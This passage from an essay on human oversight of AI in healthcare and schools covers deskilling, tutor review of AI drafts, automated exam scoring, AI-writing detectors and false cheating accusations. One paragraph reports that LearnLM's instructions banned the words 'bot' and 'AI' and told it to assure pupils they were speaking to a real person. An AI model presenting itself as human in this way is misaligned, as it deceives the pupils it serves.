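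Agweyu and colleagues mention other reasons the trial could have missed a real benefit. Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, which leaves less to improve, and officers in the same clinic may have passed on what they learned from the adviser. None of these reasons is evidence that there was a benefit. Simulations suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions, the outcomes that matter most.

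### If doctors can no longer judge unaided

In both trials, people had to notice when the machine was wrong, and they may get worse at this after relying on it for years. If an AI is right 90% of the time, and a doctor keeps 95% of its correct answers and corrects half of its errors, together they are right 90.5% of the time, slightly better than the AI alone. If her skill fades and she corrects only 30% of the errors, they are right 88.5% of the time, and patients would do better without her final decision. Deskilling, the loss of a professional's unaided ability through reliance on a system, would therefore undermine the accuracy argument for the final-decision rule even if the machine did not improve.

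The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-spotting software at the end of 2021. The software then switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before it arrived with those from the three months after.

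| Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
| After, on days without it | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| After, on days with it | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

The fall of six percentage points in unaided examinations is unlikely to be chance alone, because its plausible range is 1.6 to 10.5 points. It persisted after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, and most of them got worse. In comments reported by The Hospitalist, the researchers said the result "points to a genuine change in behavior".

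However, the study has no comparison group, and other things changed during it. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the heavier workload may have affected the results. Patients from the waiting lists may also have differed from earlier patients in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as would be expected if those centres had simply had a good few months beforehand.

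The last row of the table is a reason for further caution. On days with the software, doctors found fewer adenomas than they had found without it a few months earlier, although that difference could be due to chance. Randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection. The Polish figures fit two explanations. A simple one is that something lowered detection on all days, and the software made up for part of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that the trials exaggerate the benefit, because the doctors in them had become worse at working without AI.

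Even if the software caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it, because the doctors may only have stopped looking as hard. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced would be unlikely to change much in skill over a few months for unrelated reasons, but it is just as hard to believe that they forgot how to recognise an adenoma in three months. The study cites one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they had the software, and another in which readers of mammograms found less when they expected help from a computer. A doctor who has stopped looking hard could recover quickly once she knows she is working without the software, while a lost skill would take retraining.

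The usual remedy for loss of skill is regular practice without AI, but the Polish doctors already did nearly half of their examinations with the software off. If the software caused their detection rates to fall, this practice didn't prevent the decline.

MASAI allows a rough check on whether using AI made radiologists worse at reading without it, because the same 16 radiologists read for both groups. They rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with or without AI. In the standard group, they found about 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women among the first 40,000 and about 4.6 among the remaining 12,800 or so. A drop of that size could easily be chance, so it isn't clear evidence that their skills declined, and the trial wasn't designed to test for that.

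The wider evidence on lost skills is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?* draws on a literature search up to August 2026, but its studies were selected by judgement rather than exhaustively. Its only evidence that doctors lose unaided skill is the Polish study, which it calls a signal rather than a demonstrated effect. Budzyń and colleagues themselves ask for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in a random order.

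### Doctors who learn with AI

Experienced doctors can lose a skill they once had. A trainee might never acquire it, because the software does the part of the work that would have taught her, or she might learn it wrongly by copying the software's mistakes. Never learning a skill or learning it wrongly could be worse than losing it, because the hospital has no earlier performance to compare hers with and she has no memory of doing better.

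The Polish study included no trainees, so it can't show whether they lose skills. The evidence that trainees fail to gain skills is also indirect. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Lau and colleagues that gave the same polyp software to endoscopists in training and measured how many adenomas they found. Finding more adenomas with the marks on the screen doesn't show that a trainee has learned to find them by herself. To test that, a study would have to have her work without the marks for a while and compare her with trainees who had never had them.

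MASAI's rules could also limit the practice beginners get. Because only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, a beginner in the AI group could read only the mammograms that had two readers, about 7% of the total. She would see more cancers per hour than in ordinary double reading but far fewer normal breasts, and telling harmless variation from disease is a large part of the job. Nobody has shown whether this makes for better or worse radiologists. A hospital that adopts the system would have to decide how to give beginners the practice that double reading used to provide.

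The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how a doctor could begin to learn a skill wrongly. When the suggested rating was wrong, inexperienced radiologists usually gave a wrong one too. If nobody corrects the mistake, a trainee may remember that rating as the right one for that kind of scan. But the experiment didn't test what the radiologists remembered afterwards, so this remains a guess.

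Software could also teach trainees. If an adviser explains why a breathless infant needs a heart examination, an officer may do one unprompted the next time. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on automated reasoning could erode skills, but also say a well-designed adviser might improve them. Clinics like Penda's could test this fairly cheaply by turning the adviser off for a few randomly chosen weeks and having physicians compare the notes their officers wrote in those weeks with notes by officers who had never used it. If their officers' notes were worse, the clinics would know that the officers had come to depend on the adviser, and if the notes were better, that they had learned from it.

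## Teachers who supervise AI tutoring and lesson planning

A patient benefits from the right treatment whoever thought of it, so anything the officer learns from software like AI Consult is a bonus. But the purpose of a school is learning, so a correct message from an AI tutor can still be bad teaching. For example, if a pupil is stuck on the equation 3(x + 2) = 18, a program could correctly tell her that x is 4, but she would probably learn more from a question about what to do with the brackets.

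Tutors also make many more decisions than radiologists, and smaller ones. A radiologist signs one report per scan, while a tutor chatting with three pupils has to decide after every reply whether to ask a question, give a hint, offer praise or let the pupil move on. A poor choice rarely does serious harm, and the tutor can often fix it a minute later. Checking each message as carefully as a mammogram is hard to justify, although a year of slightly poor messages could leave a pupil well behind.

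The results are also harder to interpret in teaching than in medicine. A biopsy can show whether the radiologist was right. If a pupil solves the next equation, the tutor's question may have helped, but she may also have copied the steps or already known the method. Lasting understanding shows only weeks later, after many other lessons.

The pupil also has to do the work herself. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) ran a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 Tennessee schools, and concluded in *One Click Away* that the main obstacle was getting pupils to use it. The news site LA School Report describes a study of an AI tutoring program in which pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although the schools expected two 30-minute sessions. Even a teacher who corrected every message from such a program would make little difference, because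 pupils would read so few of them.

### Suggestions that a tutor can ignore

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial in which human tutors taught pupils and some of the tutors had an AI tool that pupils never saw. The researchers worked with FEV Tutor, a company whose tutors teach maths by text chat, and a school district in the southern United States. The pupils were in grades 3 to 6 and had scored below grade level on a state test. When a pupil made a mistake, a tutor with the tool could press a button to see three suggested replies. The tutor could send one, edit it, ask for others based on a different teaching strategy, or ignore them all.

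The researchers randomly assigned tutors, not pupils, to use the tool or work without it, so a pupil might have a tutor with the tool one day and a tutor without it the next. Over seven weeks in spring 2024, 783 tutors taught 1,013 pupils in 4,136 sessions. The main outcome was the share of sessions in which the pupil passed the "exit ticket", a short test required to move on to the next lesson.

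| Tutors | Passed without the tool | Passed with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 66% |
| Lower-rated | 56% | 65% |
| Less experienced | 61% | 68% |

Weaker tutors gained most, unlike the weaker radiologists in Yu and colleagues' study. The company had rated the tutors before the trial by observing their sessions, so the pattern isn't the statistical illusion that Yu and colleagues warned about. Novice tutors may not know what a good reply looks like, but can use one as soon as they see it.

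The tutors' messages support this explanation. Tutors with the tool asked pupils to explain their reasoning about 10% more often, and gave generic encouragement, such as "That's a good try!", less often. Wang and colleagues estimate that having access to the tool raised the pass rate by 4 percentage points and that using it raised the rate by 14, which implies that tutors used it in fewer than a third of their sessions. In interviews, some tutors said the tool's suggestions were "too smart" for the pupil's grade and needed simplifying.

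This is good evidence of augmentation, but the trial can't show synergy because it had no group that the AI taught alone. It also found no significant improvement in end-of-year maths scores, but most pupils spent little time with tutors who had the tool, so the trial was unlikely to detect one.

### A tutor who approves every message

In a later British trial, the AI wrote the messages and the tutor checked them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes the trial, which Google's LearnLM team ran with Eedi, a company that runs a maths platform for schools, so both were testing their own products. In May and June 2025, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 took part at five secondary schools. The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers.

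A pupil who got the first question in a unit wrong received help and then tried the question again. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to a short written hint and 74 to a chat with a tutor. For each chat, they also randomly chose whether the tutor wrote the messages or supervised LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model trained for teaching. In the supervised chats, LearnLM drafted every message, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it.

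| Pupil's result | Written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of chat were clearly better than written hints at correcting mistakes. The last row is the most interesting because it shows whether pupils could use what they learned on a new topic. Pupils whose tutor supervised LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better there than pupils whose tutor wrote the messages, but the plausible range is from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The comparison is also based on 704 results from at most 74 pupils. The trial is therefore decent evidence that supervised LearnLM taught about as well as an experienced tutor over a few weeks, but only weak evidence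 that it taught better.

Pupils couldn't tell from the screen which kind of chat they were in, although the researchers had told them that tutors might use AI support. The instructions to LearnLM banned the words "bot" and "AI", and included a sample reply to rude pupils that said "please remember you are speaking to a real person!". A school could defend that reply only if a tutor reads each message before sending it.

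### What an approval rate can show

Tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts without changes. The share rises to 76.4% if it includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. This could mean that the drafts were good, that the tutors didn't check them carefully, or both.

The pupils' results suggest that the drafts were mostly good, since a tutor who approved many bad messages would probably have taught worse than one who wrote their own. LearnLM's task was also easy in some respects, because it received the question, the pupil's wrong answer, and an explanation of the misconception that usually leads to that answer. A history teacher discussing an essay with a pupil doesn't start with such a clear account of the pupil's mistake.

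The tutors also seem to have read the drafts. They edited or rewrote 926 of them, and the typical edit changed 59 characters. The approval rate for individual messages understates the tutors' influence on whole conversations. If a tutor has a 25.6% chance of editing each draft, he will change at least one message in 83% of six-draft conversations. Edits probably cluster in difficult conversations, so the true share may be lower.

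The trial doesn't show what share of LearnLM's errors the tutors caught. It reports only five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. In one, LearnLM gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed it to 3. But according to the paper's description, the search for errors covered the drafts that tutors had edited. The count would leave out any wrong draft that a tutor approved without editing it, so 0.1% is a minimum.

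This gap is more serious because several pupils often needed help at once. In a survey after the trial, 14 of the 17 tutors said LearnLM was most useful for letting them handle several chats at the same time. A company could respond by giving tutors more pupils, until they approve drafts because they have no time to read them. The tutors would then be reverse centaurs, even if the approval rate stayed at 76%.

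On balance, the evidence favours a good system over weak checking as the explanation, at least for this kind of maths. Weak checking remains possible because nobody tested the tutors. Eedi could plant wrong drafts and count how many the tutors stop, or have other teachers review a random sample of approved messages. It could also let LearnLM send some messages unchecked in low-stakes practice, to see whether the tutors' edits help pupils. Eedi's *Launched* announces a second randomised trial of its AI tutor.

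### Overrides about timing

Most of the tutors' edits changed the pace or tone of the conversation and had little to do with facts. Tutors changed the pace in 44.3% of edits, usually to let a pupil who had found the answer move on, and the tone in another 19.5%. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after pupils had lost patience, and one tutor imagined a pupil's reaction as "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

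An example in the paper shows how hard it is to judge such edits. LearnLM had told a pupil her answer was correct and asked her to explain why. The tutor replaced the question with the explanation, about multiplying the whole of p − 3 by 4. This edit may have kept a frustrated pupil working, or it may have taken away her chance to find out that she had guessed. Nobody recorded what she would have learned from the original question, whereas a doctor's override can eventually prove right or wrong.

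An experiment by Sun and colleagues in Kenya provides some more direct evidence that teachers' overrides can help. EdTech Hub's *How might we help teachers build more engaging, adaptive learning experiences* reports that pupils using a learning program got higher scores when teachers could override the content it suggested. The scores came from digital exercises, so they may not reflect wider learning, but unlike the LearnLM trial, the experiment compared classes where teachers could override the program with classes where they could not.

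### Faster lesson plans

A teacher who uses AI to plan a lesson has more time to check the AI's output than a tutor in a live chat. Fassbender studied two "teacher-centaurs", early adopters whom he calls Mrs. Lamont and Mr. Hogan. In 2023 he interviewed each of them for about an hour and collected 21 pages of their ChatGPT logs.

Mrs. Lamont had taught for 12 years, and her school wanted her to merge English and social studies into a single course. In five minutes, ChatGPT gave her a sequence of six units with essential questions, standards and a reading list. A few years earlier, she and two colleagues had spent eight hours revising their materials for new state standards. The comparison overstates the time saved, because the two tasks were different and she still had to adapt ChatGPT's draft, but she no longer expected to spend her summer planning.

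Mr. Hogan was in his third year of teaching and still wrote many lessons from scratch. He said ChatGPT got him "90% of the way" and that the results were much like what he would have produced alone after hours of frustration. He also used it to run discussions of 12 dystopian novels, most of which he hadn't read, by asking for summaries of the chapters each group had chosen. This gave his pupils a wider choice of books, but if a summary had contained an invented event, he would have had trouble noticing because he lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

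Both teachers said the time they saved improved their lives outside school. Fassbender concludes that AI helps such teachers work faster but doesn't give them better ideas, and his later work criticises AI platforms for treating productivity as the goal. His worry is reasonable, because a school could fill the hours Mr. Hogan saved with another class, and his pupils would gain nothing from the faster planning. Saved time also doesn't fix low pay or poor working conditions. Mr. Hogan later left teaching for a job in sales and marketing, and Mrs. Lamont applied for a sabbatical to study or look for a new profession. Two volunteers can't show how AI affects teachers in general, and neither case includes a measure of what pupils learned.

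Larger studies still leave that question open. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales (2026), in *Complementing Teachers*, randomly assigned low-income public secondary schools in Bogotá to an AI platform that helps maths teachers plan lessons for pupils at different levels. This design can measure the effect on pupils, but the findings are still preliminary.

### How much teachers change

*Shiksha Copilot* (2025), a study of AI lesson plans in Indian schools with few resources, found that the amount of editing varied by subject and reviewer. The maths specialists who revised the plans mostly corrected the assessment sections, where multiple-choice questions had wrong options or repeated answers. Some reviewers considered themselves stricter than others. The quality of a plan may therefore depend on the reviewer as well as the AI.

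*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) has better figures for feedback on pupils' answers. It examined 1,349 drafts that 117 teachers reviewed on Tutoria, a Brazilian platform for marking short answers. Teachers sent 77.8% of the drafts unchanged, much like the LearnLM tutors, and 57 of the 117 never edited one.

That second figure is less worrying than it seems. Teachers reviewed 11.5 drafts on average, but the number varied widely, and many probably saw only a few. A teacher who edits 22% of drafts has a 47% chance of sending three in a row unchanged. The teachers on Tutoria had also marked each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect before the AI wrote anything, so they had already made the main judgement and, when they sent a draft unchanged, left only the explanation to the AI.

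When teachers did edit the drafts, they mostly shortened them. The edited drafts went from an average of 48 words to 41 and often lost some explanation. A shorter comment may be easier for a pupil to use, or it may leave out the part she needed. Borchers and colleagues had no data on what pupils learned from either version. They also warn that a teacher may accept a draft because she is short of time, not because she agrees with it.

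A program given only the AI's text could predict which drafts teachers would edit, with an AUC of about 75%, though that estimate is imprecise. Borchers and colleagues suggest using such predictions to point teachers to the drafts most likely to need attention. But the program learns from teachers' past edits, so if teachers usually flag long drafts and miss subtle errors, it will do the same.

### Which pupils get the teacher's attention

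When every pupil in a class works with software, the teacher can't follow each screen, so she decides whom to help partly from a dashboard that summarises the pupils' progress. Knoop-van Campen, Wise and Molenaar found in *The equalizing effect of teacher dashboards on feedback in K–12 classrooms* that dashboards can make feedback more even across pupils of different abilities. In *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, Gurung, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which directing teachers' time to struggling pupils improved learning for the whole group.

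Ordinary use looks less encouraging. Jin, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects*, analysed records from 339 pupils in 14 American classes that used MATHia, software that guides pupils through maths problems step by step. Teachers pressed a button on the dashboard whenever they had helped someone. Pupils whom the teacher had never helped before got help in 2.6% of their sessions, compared with 6.8% for pupils who had already had some. About half of the pupils received all the recorded help. (The paper describes this as the split in an average session, but teachers recorded a visit in only 3.8% of pupils' sessions, which is too few for that.)

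Returning to the same pupils can make sense if they need the most help, and teachers did give less attention to pupils who had recently mastered new skills. But pupils who sat idle in one session were slightly less likely to get help in the next. In separate interviews, nine teachers said they tried to share their attention fairly. A dashboard could help them by showing which pupils they haven't visited lately, as well as who is stuck now.

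Jin and colleagues also found that teachers' help was correlated with learning in the same session but didn't predict new skills in the next one. This is only weak evidence that the benefit fades, because their measure estimates a pupil's mastery from her general ability, the difficulty of the skill and the amount of practice. A pupil who understands fractions after a teacher's visit would look no different from one who doesn't, unless she then did more practice. Every class in the study had a dashboard, so the study can't show whether the dashboard changed which pupils teachers helped.

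Chatbots make the selection problem harder because there is far more to read. In *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), teachers who set up chatbots for their pupils wanted alerts so that they wouldn't have to check every conversation. Teachers who rely on alerts may not help a pupil whose confusion doesn't trigger one. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) presents a prototype that uses AI to summarise pupils' chats and warn of problems. Its designers acknowledge that the summaries can be incomplete or wrong, and that they haven't observed how teachers or pupils behave with it over time.

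### Whether teachers lose skills

None of these studies measured whether teachers who use AI become worse at planning, explaining or giving feedback without it. EdTech Hub mentions a risk of "cognitive atrophy" in teachers and pupils, but this is a concern from the literature, not a finding about teachers.

The few relevant observations suggest the opposite. Three of the five LearnLM tutors interviewed said they had learned from its drafts. One had previously tried to identify a pupil's misconception herself, but began asking the pupil why she had chosen her answer. The tutors in the American trial also asked for more explanations when they had the tool. But Wang and colleagues measured this while the tutors still had it, and they leave open whether such skills last. A simple test would be to compare the tutors' messages after they lost access with those of tutors who never had it.

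New teachers may lose more than experienced ones by relying on AI to plan lessons. Mr. Hogan said that without ChatGPT he would have spent three hours "banging my head against the wall" over a lesson. Some of that time would surely have been wasted, but some of it might have taught him to tell a good plan from a bad one, a skill he needs to correct the last 10% of ChatGPT's plans. Schools have no routine measure like the adenoma detection rate to show whether teachers are getting worse at planning without AI, so a decline could go unnoticed for years.

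## Marking, cheating accusations and placement of students

A wrong exam mark, a false accusation of cheating or a place in the wrong class can affect a pupil for years, whereas a teacher can replace a poor lesson plan the following week. Programs now suggest marks, estimate how much of an essay a chatbot wrote, and predict who will drop out. In each case the teacher may see a number before forming a view of the pupil.

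### How Texas marks ten million answers

Since December 2023, a computer has marked most of the written answers in STAAR, the exams Texas gives its pupils every year. An earlier redesign had added many more written questions. Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the state expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers in 2024, down from about 6,000 the year before.

The scoring engine, which is not a chatbot, learns from answers that people have already marked, using features such as grammar, spelling and sentence variety, and others that capture meaning. For an essay, one model predicts the first human scorer's mark, another predicts the second's, and the engine outputs the most likely total. Because it is trained to predict human marks, the engine will learn to undervalue an unusual argument if the scorers do.

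People can review such marks in several ways. They can check every script, a random sample, or only the scripts on which the program is unsure. Texas combines the last two. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million answers from the reading and writing tests, and lists three groups that went to a human scorer:

- a random sample of about 10%;
- answers with unusual features, such as words the engine had not met before;
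- answers on which the engine's confidence was in the lowest tenth.

Together these made up 28.2% of the answers. The human scorers didn't see the engine's mark, which protects them from being swayed by it, and their own mark was final. For the other 72% or so, the engine was an autonomous system, since its mark counted without anyone confirming it. Some of those answers got an automatic zero. In third grade, 9.6% of essays had fewer than nine words and another 5.4% mostly copied the passage or the question.

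On the random sample, the engine gave the same mark as a person for 87.1% of short answers, while two people agreed on 84.8%. Agreement was lower on essays. Two people marking an essay's ideas from 0 to 3 agreed between 60% and 69% of the time, depending on the grade, and the engine's models matched human marks slightly more often. The engine therefore agrees with human scorers about as often as they agree with each other. That is a fair standard for a replacement, but agreement doesn't show that either mark is right.

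The low-confidence route seems to work as intended. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) says that answers that take this route are often on the border between two marks. On the short answers among them, the engine agreed with people 15 percentage points less often than on the random sample, while agreement between two people was only 6 points lower. The weak point is answers that the engine marks wrongly with high confidence, because only the random check can catch them, and it misses about nine in ten.

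### What rescoring can and can't show

A school district or parent who doubts a mark can ask for a person to rescore the answer. According to the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), Dallas sent in 5,420 tests in 2025, and 35% received a higher score. At one high school, seven pupils went from failing their English test to passing it.

Districts choose the tests they expect to go up, and the agency never lowers a mark on review, so the results don't show that the engine gets a third of all tests wrong. Ordinary disagreement between the engine and a person would also produce many increases. On the 2024 essays, the engine's total for ideas matched the human total only 49% to 59% of the time. If the mismatches were equally likely in both directions, rescoring a random batch would raise between a fifth and a quarter of these marks. Rescoring shows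 whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right. An appeals court made a similar point in July 2025, when it ruled against districts that had sued over the scoring.

The third-grade results are harder to dismiss. Dallas submitted about 450 tests for rescoring, and 85% of the scores went up, nearly 40% of them by four points or more on a ten-point scale. Automatic zeros might be one cause, because an essay wrongly given a zero could gain several points, but the published figures don't show how many of the rescored essays started at zero.

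The state defends itself by saying that only about 6,200 of more than 3 million reading tests had their marks changed after rescoring. That isn't an error rate either, because nobody rescored the rest. An appeal costs $50 unless the mark goes up, and the principal of the Dallas high school, where most families have low incomes, doubted that parents would risk the money. A right to human review on request protects pupils best when their school can pay for it.

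Texas later added a better safeguard. Since December 2025, it has automatically rescored essays when a pupil is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). This directs people's attention to the pupils for whom one point matters most, whether or not the engine was confident. A pupil who wrongly lost four points may still be too far from the next level to qualify for rescoring.

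### Marking with a chatbot

A general chatbot may not have learned from thousands of marked answers to the same question, so a school can't assume it will match Texas's engine. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* describes a study in which two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 undergraduate bioscience essays. Their average marks were usually higher than those of human markers, and in one case the ChatGPT and human marks were 40 points apart out of 100. ChatGPT tended to mark weak essays too high and strong ones too low compared with the human markers. A university couldn't correct this by subtracting the same number of marks from everyone, because that would push the strong essays' marks even lower.

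Agreement between AI and human markers depends on the model, the prompt and the institution, according to the full title of *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments is specific to model* (2026). A university that relies on another's test results may therefore have the wrong figures, and it would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

The cautious response is to have a teacher review every script. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) takes this approach. The model proposes marks and feedback, the system flags uncertain or inconsistent cases, and the instructor remains responsible for the final mark. Unlike the scorers in Texas, the instructor sees the machine's mark, so the arrangement depends on whether teachers will correct it when it is wrong.

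### Teachers who see a wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's five answers, a list showing which were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was too harsh for pupils with four correct answers, who deserved 8, and too generous for those with one, who deserved 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked for the teacher's own mark.

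| Suggested mark of 5 | Average error left if "a colleague" gave it | Average error left if "an AI" gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh by 3 points | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too generous by 3 points | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Teachers corrected roughly half of the error when a mark was too low and somewhat less when it was too high, even though they could have found the right mark by counting. After statistical adjustment, the error left in the low marks was 0.3 points (22%) larger when the marks were labelled as an AI's rather than a colleague's. The label made no clear difference to the error left in the high marks. This pattern is worse for pupils than the reverse, because the AI label left their unfairly low marks less fully corrected.

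The label had only a modest effect, though, and most of the remaining error occurred with both labels. The experiment can't show how much of that error came from the suggestion, because every teacher saw a suggested mark of 5. Some may have thought 2 out of 10 too discouraging for a pupil who had tried, and would have given more even without a suggestion. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* describes a planned experiment meant to measure the suggestion's effect, in which one group of teachers gets no suggestion and others sometimes get a wrong one.

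Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because they thought it competent, but this explanation is shaky. Teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both situations, and they gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so they may have been partly justifying those marks. Deference seemed strongest among younger, highly educated and technologically confident teachers, but the differences between groups were too uncertain for a school to choose markers on that basis.

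Real marking could go better or worse. Errors are harder to see in essays because few have a list of correct answers, but a teacher who knows the pupil has more reason to question a surprising mark. For important exams, a school can avoid the problem as Texas does, by hiding the program's mark until the teacher has entered one, though this saves less time.

### What a detector's score means

Programs that look for AI-written text also give teachers a number that is easy to misread. The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* explains that Turnitin, a widely used checking program, reports how much of the text it considers AI-written. A score of 40% therefore refers to two fifths of the essay, not a 40% chance that the student cheated. Turnitin flags text only above a confidence threshold of 98%, but the university was still asking how the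 company calculates that figure.

Even an accurate detector flags some innocent students. Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, of which 100 are AI-written. The detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the 900 honest ones. That makes 90 correct flags and 18 false ones, so one flagged student in six is innocent. A teacher who remembers only the 2% figure might think the chance that a flagged student is innocent is one in 50.

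As with flags for a rare disease, the share of false ones depends heavily on how many students cheat.

| AI-written essays in 1,000 | True flags | False flags | Flagged students who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 14 | 1 in 20 |
| 100 | 90 | 18 | 1 in 6 |
| 20 | 18 | About 20 | Just over half |

A teacher rarely knows which row describes her class. The risk also builds up over a degree. If each honest essay independently has a 2% chance of a false flag, a student who writes 20 has a 33% chance of at least one. In practice, the flags probably fall repeatedly on the same students, because detectors react to writing style. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* (Du, Liu and Xian, 2026) cites research in which some detectors wrongly flagged the work of non-native English writers disproportionately often.

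Requiring a person to make the final decision helps only if that person can find other evidence. A radiologist can look at the patch that a program marked and judge whether it is a tumour. A lecturer who rereads a paragraph highlighted by an AI detector can see that it is bland, but plenty of students write bland paragraphs themselves. To learn how the student wrote it, the lecturer needs evidence the detector didn't use, such as earlier drafts, the document's editing history or a conversation with the student about the essay.

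### Accusations in Australia

At Australian Catholic University (ACU), staff seem to have lacked such evidence in some cases. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 allegations of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The detector rated one trainee paramedic's essay as 84% AI-written. When the student asked for further evidence, the university sent him the same essay without the highlighting. He submitted dozens of pages to show that the work was his own. Staff asked some students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has since ended.

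ACU called the figures "substantially overstated". It said that about half of confirmed breaches involved AI, that it dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation, and that it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. But Bergin's news organisation, the ABC, obtained emails and documents suggesting that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone.

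These numbers are hard to reconcile. If 90% of referrals concerned AI but only half of confirmed breaches did, an AI referral was about one-ninth as likely as other referrals to end in a confirmed breach. At most about 11% of AI referrals could have been confirmed, even if every non-AI referral was. Yet the university says it dismissed only a quarter of all referrals. Either most cases ended in some other way, or the figures in the documents and those from the university measure different things. ACU wouldn't say how many students it had wrongly accused, so outsiders can't calculate the rate of false accusations.

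A correct final decision also came too late for some students. Madeleine, a nursing student, waited six months for her university, ACU, to clear her. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she waited, and she believes this is partly why she didn't get a graduate job. The final-decision rule requires a person to weigh the evidence before a student is punished, and someone eventually did. But the harm came from the accusation and the withheld results, which the rule as usually worded doesn't cover. ACU dropped the detector in March 2025, more than a year after learning of problems with it.

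UMSU, the student union at the University of Melbourne, describes a shorter case. A student prepared for an interrogation, but the online hearing lasted about five minutes and consisted of one question about why the writing might have come up as AI-generated. The staff member told the student during the hearing that the technology was unreliable, and the university dropped the allegation a week later. The score had led to a hearing even though the staff member evidently didn't trust it much. *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, from the University of Melbourne, tells staff that a high score doesn't automatically lead to an allegation. It also says that students can't see the score or the highlighted report, which makes it harder for them to answer an allegation.

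Such cases show that wrongful accusations happen and how they harm students, but not how common they are. Students cleared by their university have more reason to speak to journalists than students who cheated, and some students who didn't cheat may have accepted a penalty to end the matter.

### Lower marks without an accusation

A detector can also harm a student whom nobody accuses of cheating. In an experiment, Du and colleagues gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese essay on online education, with an invented detection report giving the AI-written share as either 7% or 87%. For half of the teachers, the report also showed four ordinary sentences in red, with a suggestion to check them. These are the average marks out of 100.

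| Report | No highlighting | Red highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| 7% AI-written | 73.3 | 71.9 |
| 87% AI-written | 60.6 | 51.6 |

The report alone could lower a student's grade by more than 20 marks. A lower mark for originality might be reasonable if the teacher believed a chatbot wrote the essay. But teachers who saw the high score also gave the essay lower ratings for logical structure, which was the same whoever wrote it.

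The effect may be a different size in ordinary marking, because Du and colleagues used a single essay and two extreme scores, and fewer than one in ten of the teachers had ever used a detector. Still, this kind of harm would be hard to discover in a real university, because a student who gets 52 instead of 73 may never learn that the teacher saw a detector report, whereas a student accused of cheating can at least contest the evidence. The simplest protection is for the teacher to mark the essay before opening the report.

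### Predicting who will drop out

Early-warning systems estimate which pupils are likely to leave school without finishing. Wisconsin ran one from 2012 to 2023 for pupils in grades 6 to 9. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the system used more than 40 facts about each pupil, and schools received the scores without guidance on how to respond to them. The state didn't systematically record what schools did. *Identifying At-Risk K-12 Students in Multimodal Online Environments* (2020) adds that the system searched through many candidate models and averaged the best ones.

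Perdomo and colleagues evaluated the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). The scores ranked pupils accurately by risk. The researchers couldn't establish that the scores had raised graduation rates, although a small improvement is possible. They also argue that the state could have directed help about as well by choosing schools and districts instead of individual pupils, because so much of the risk depended on where a pupil went to school.

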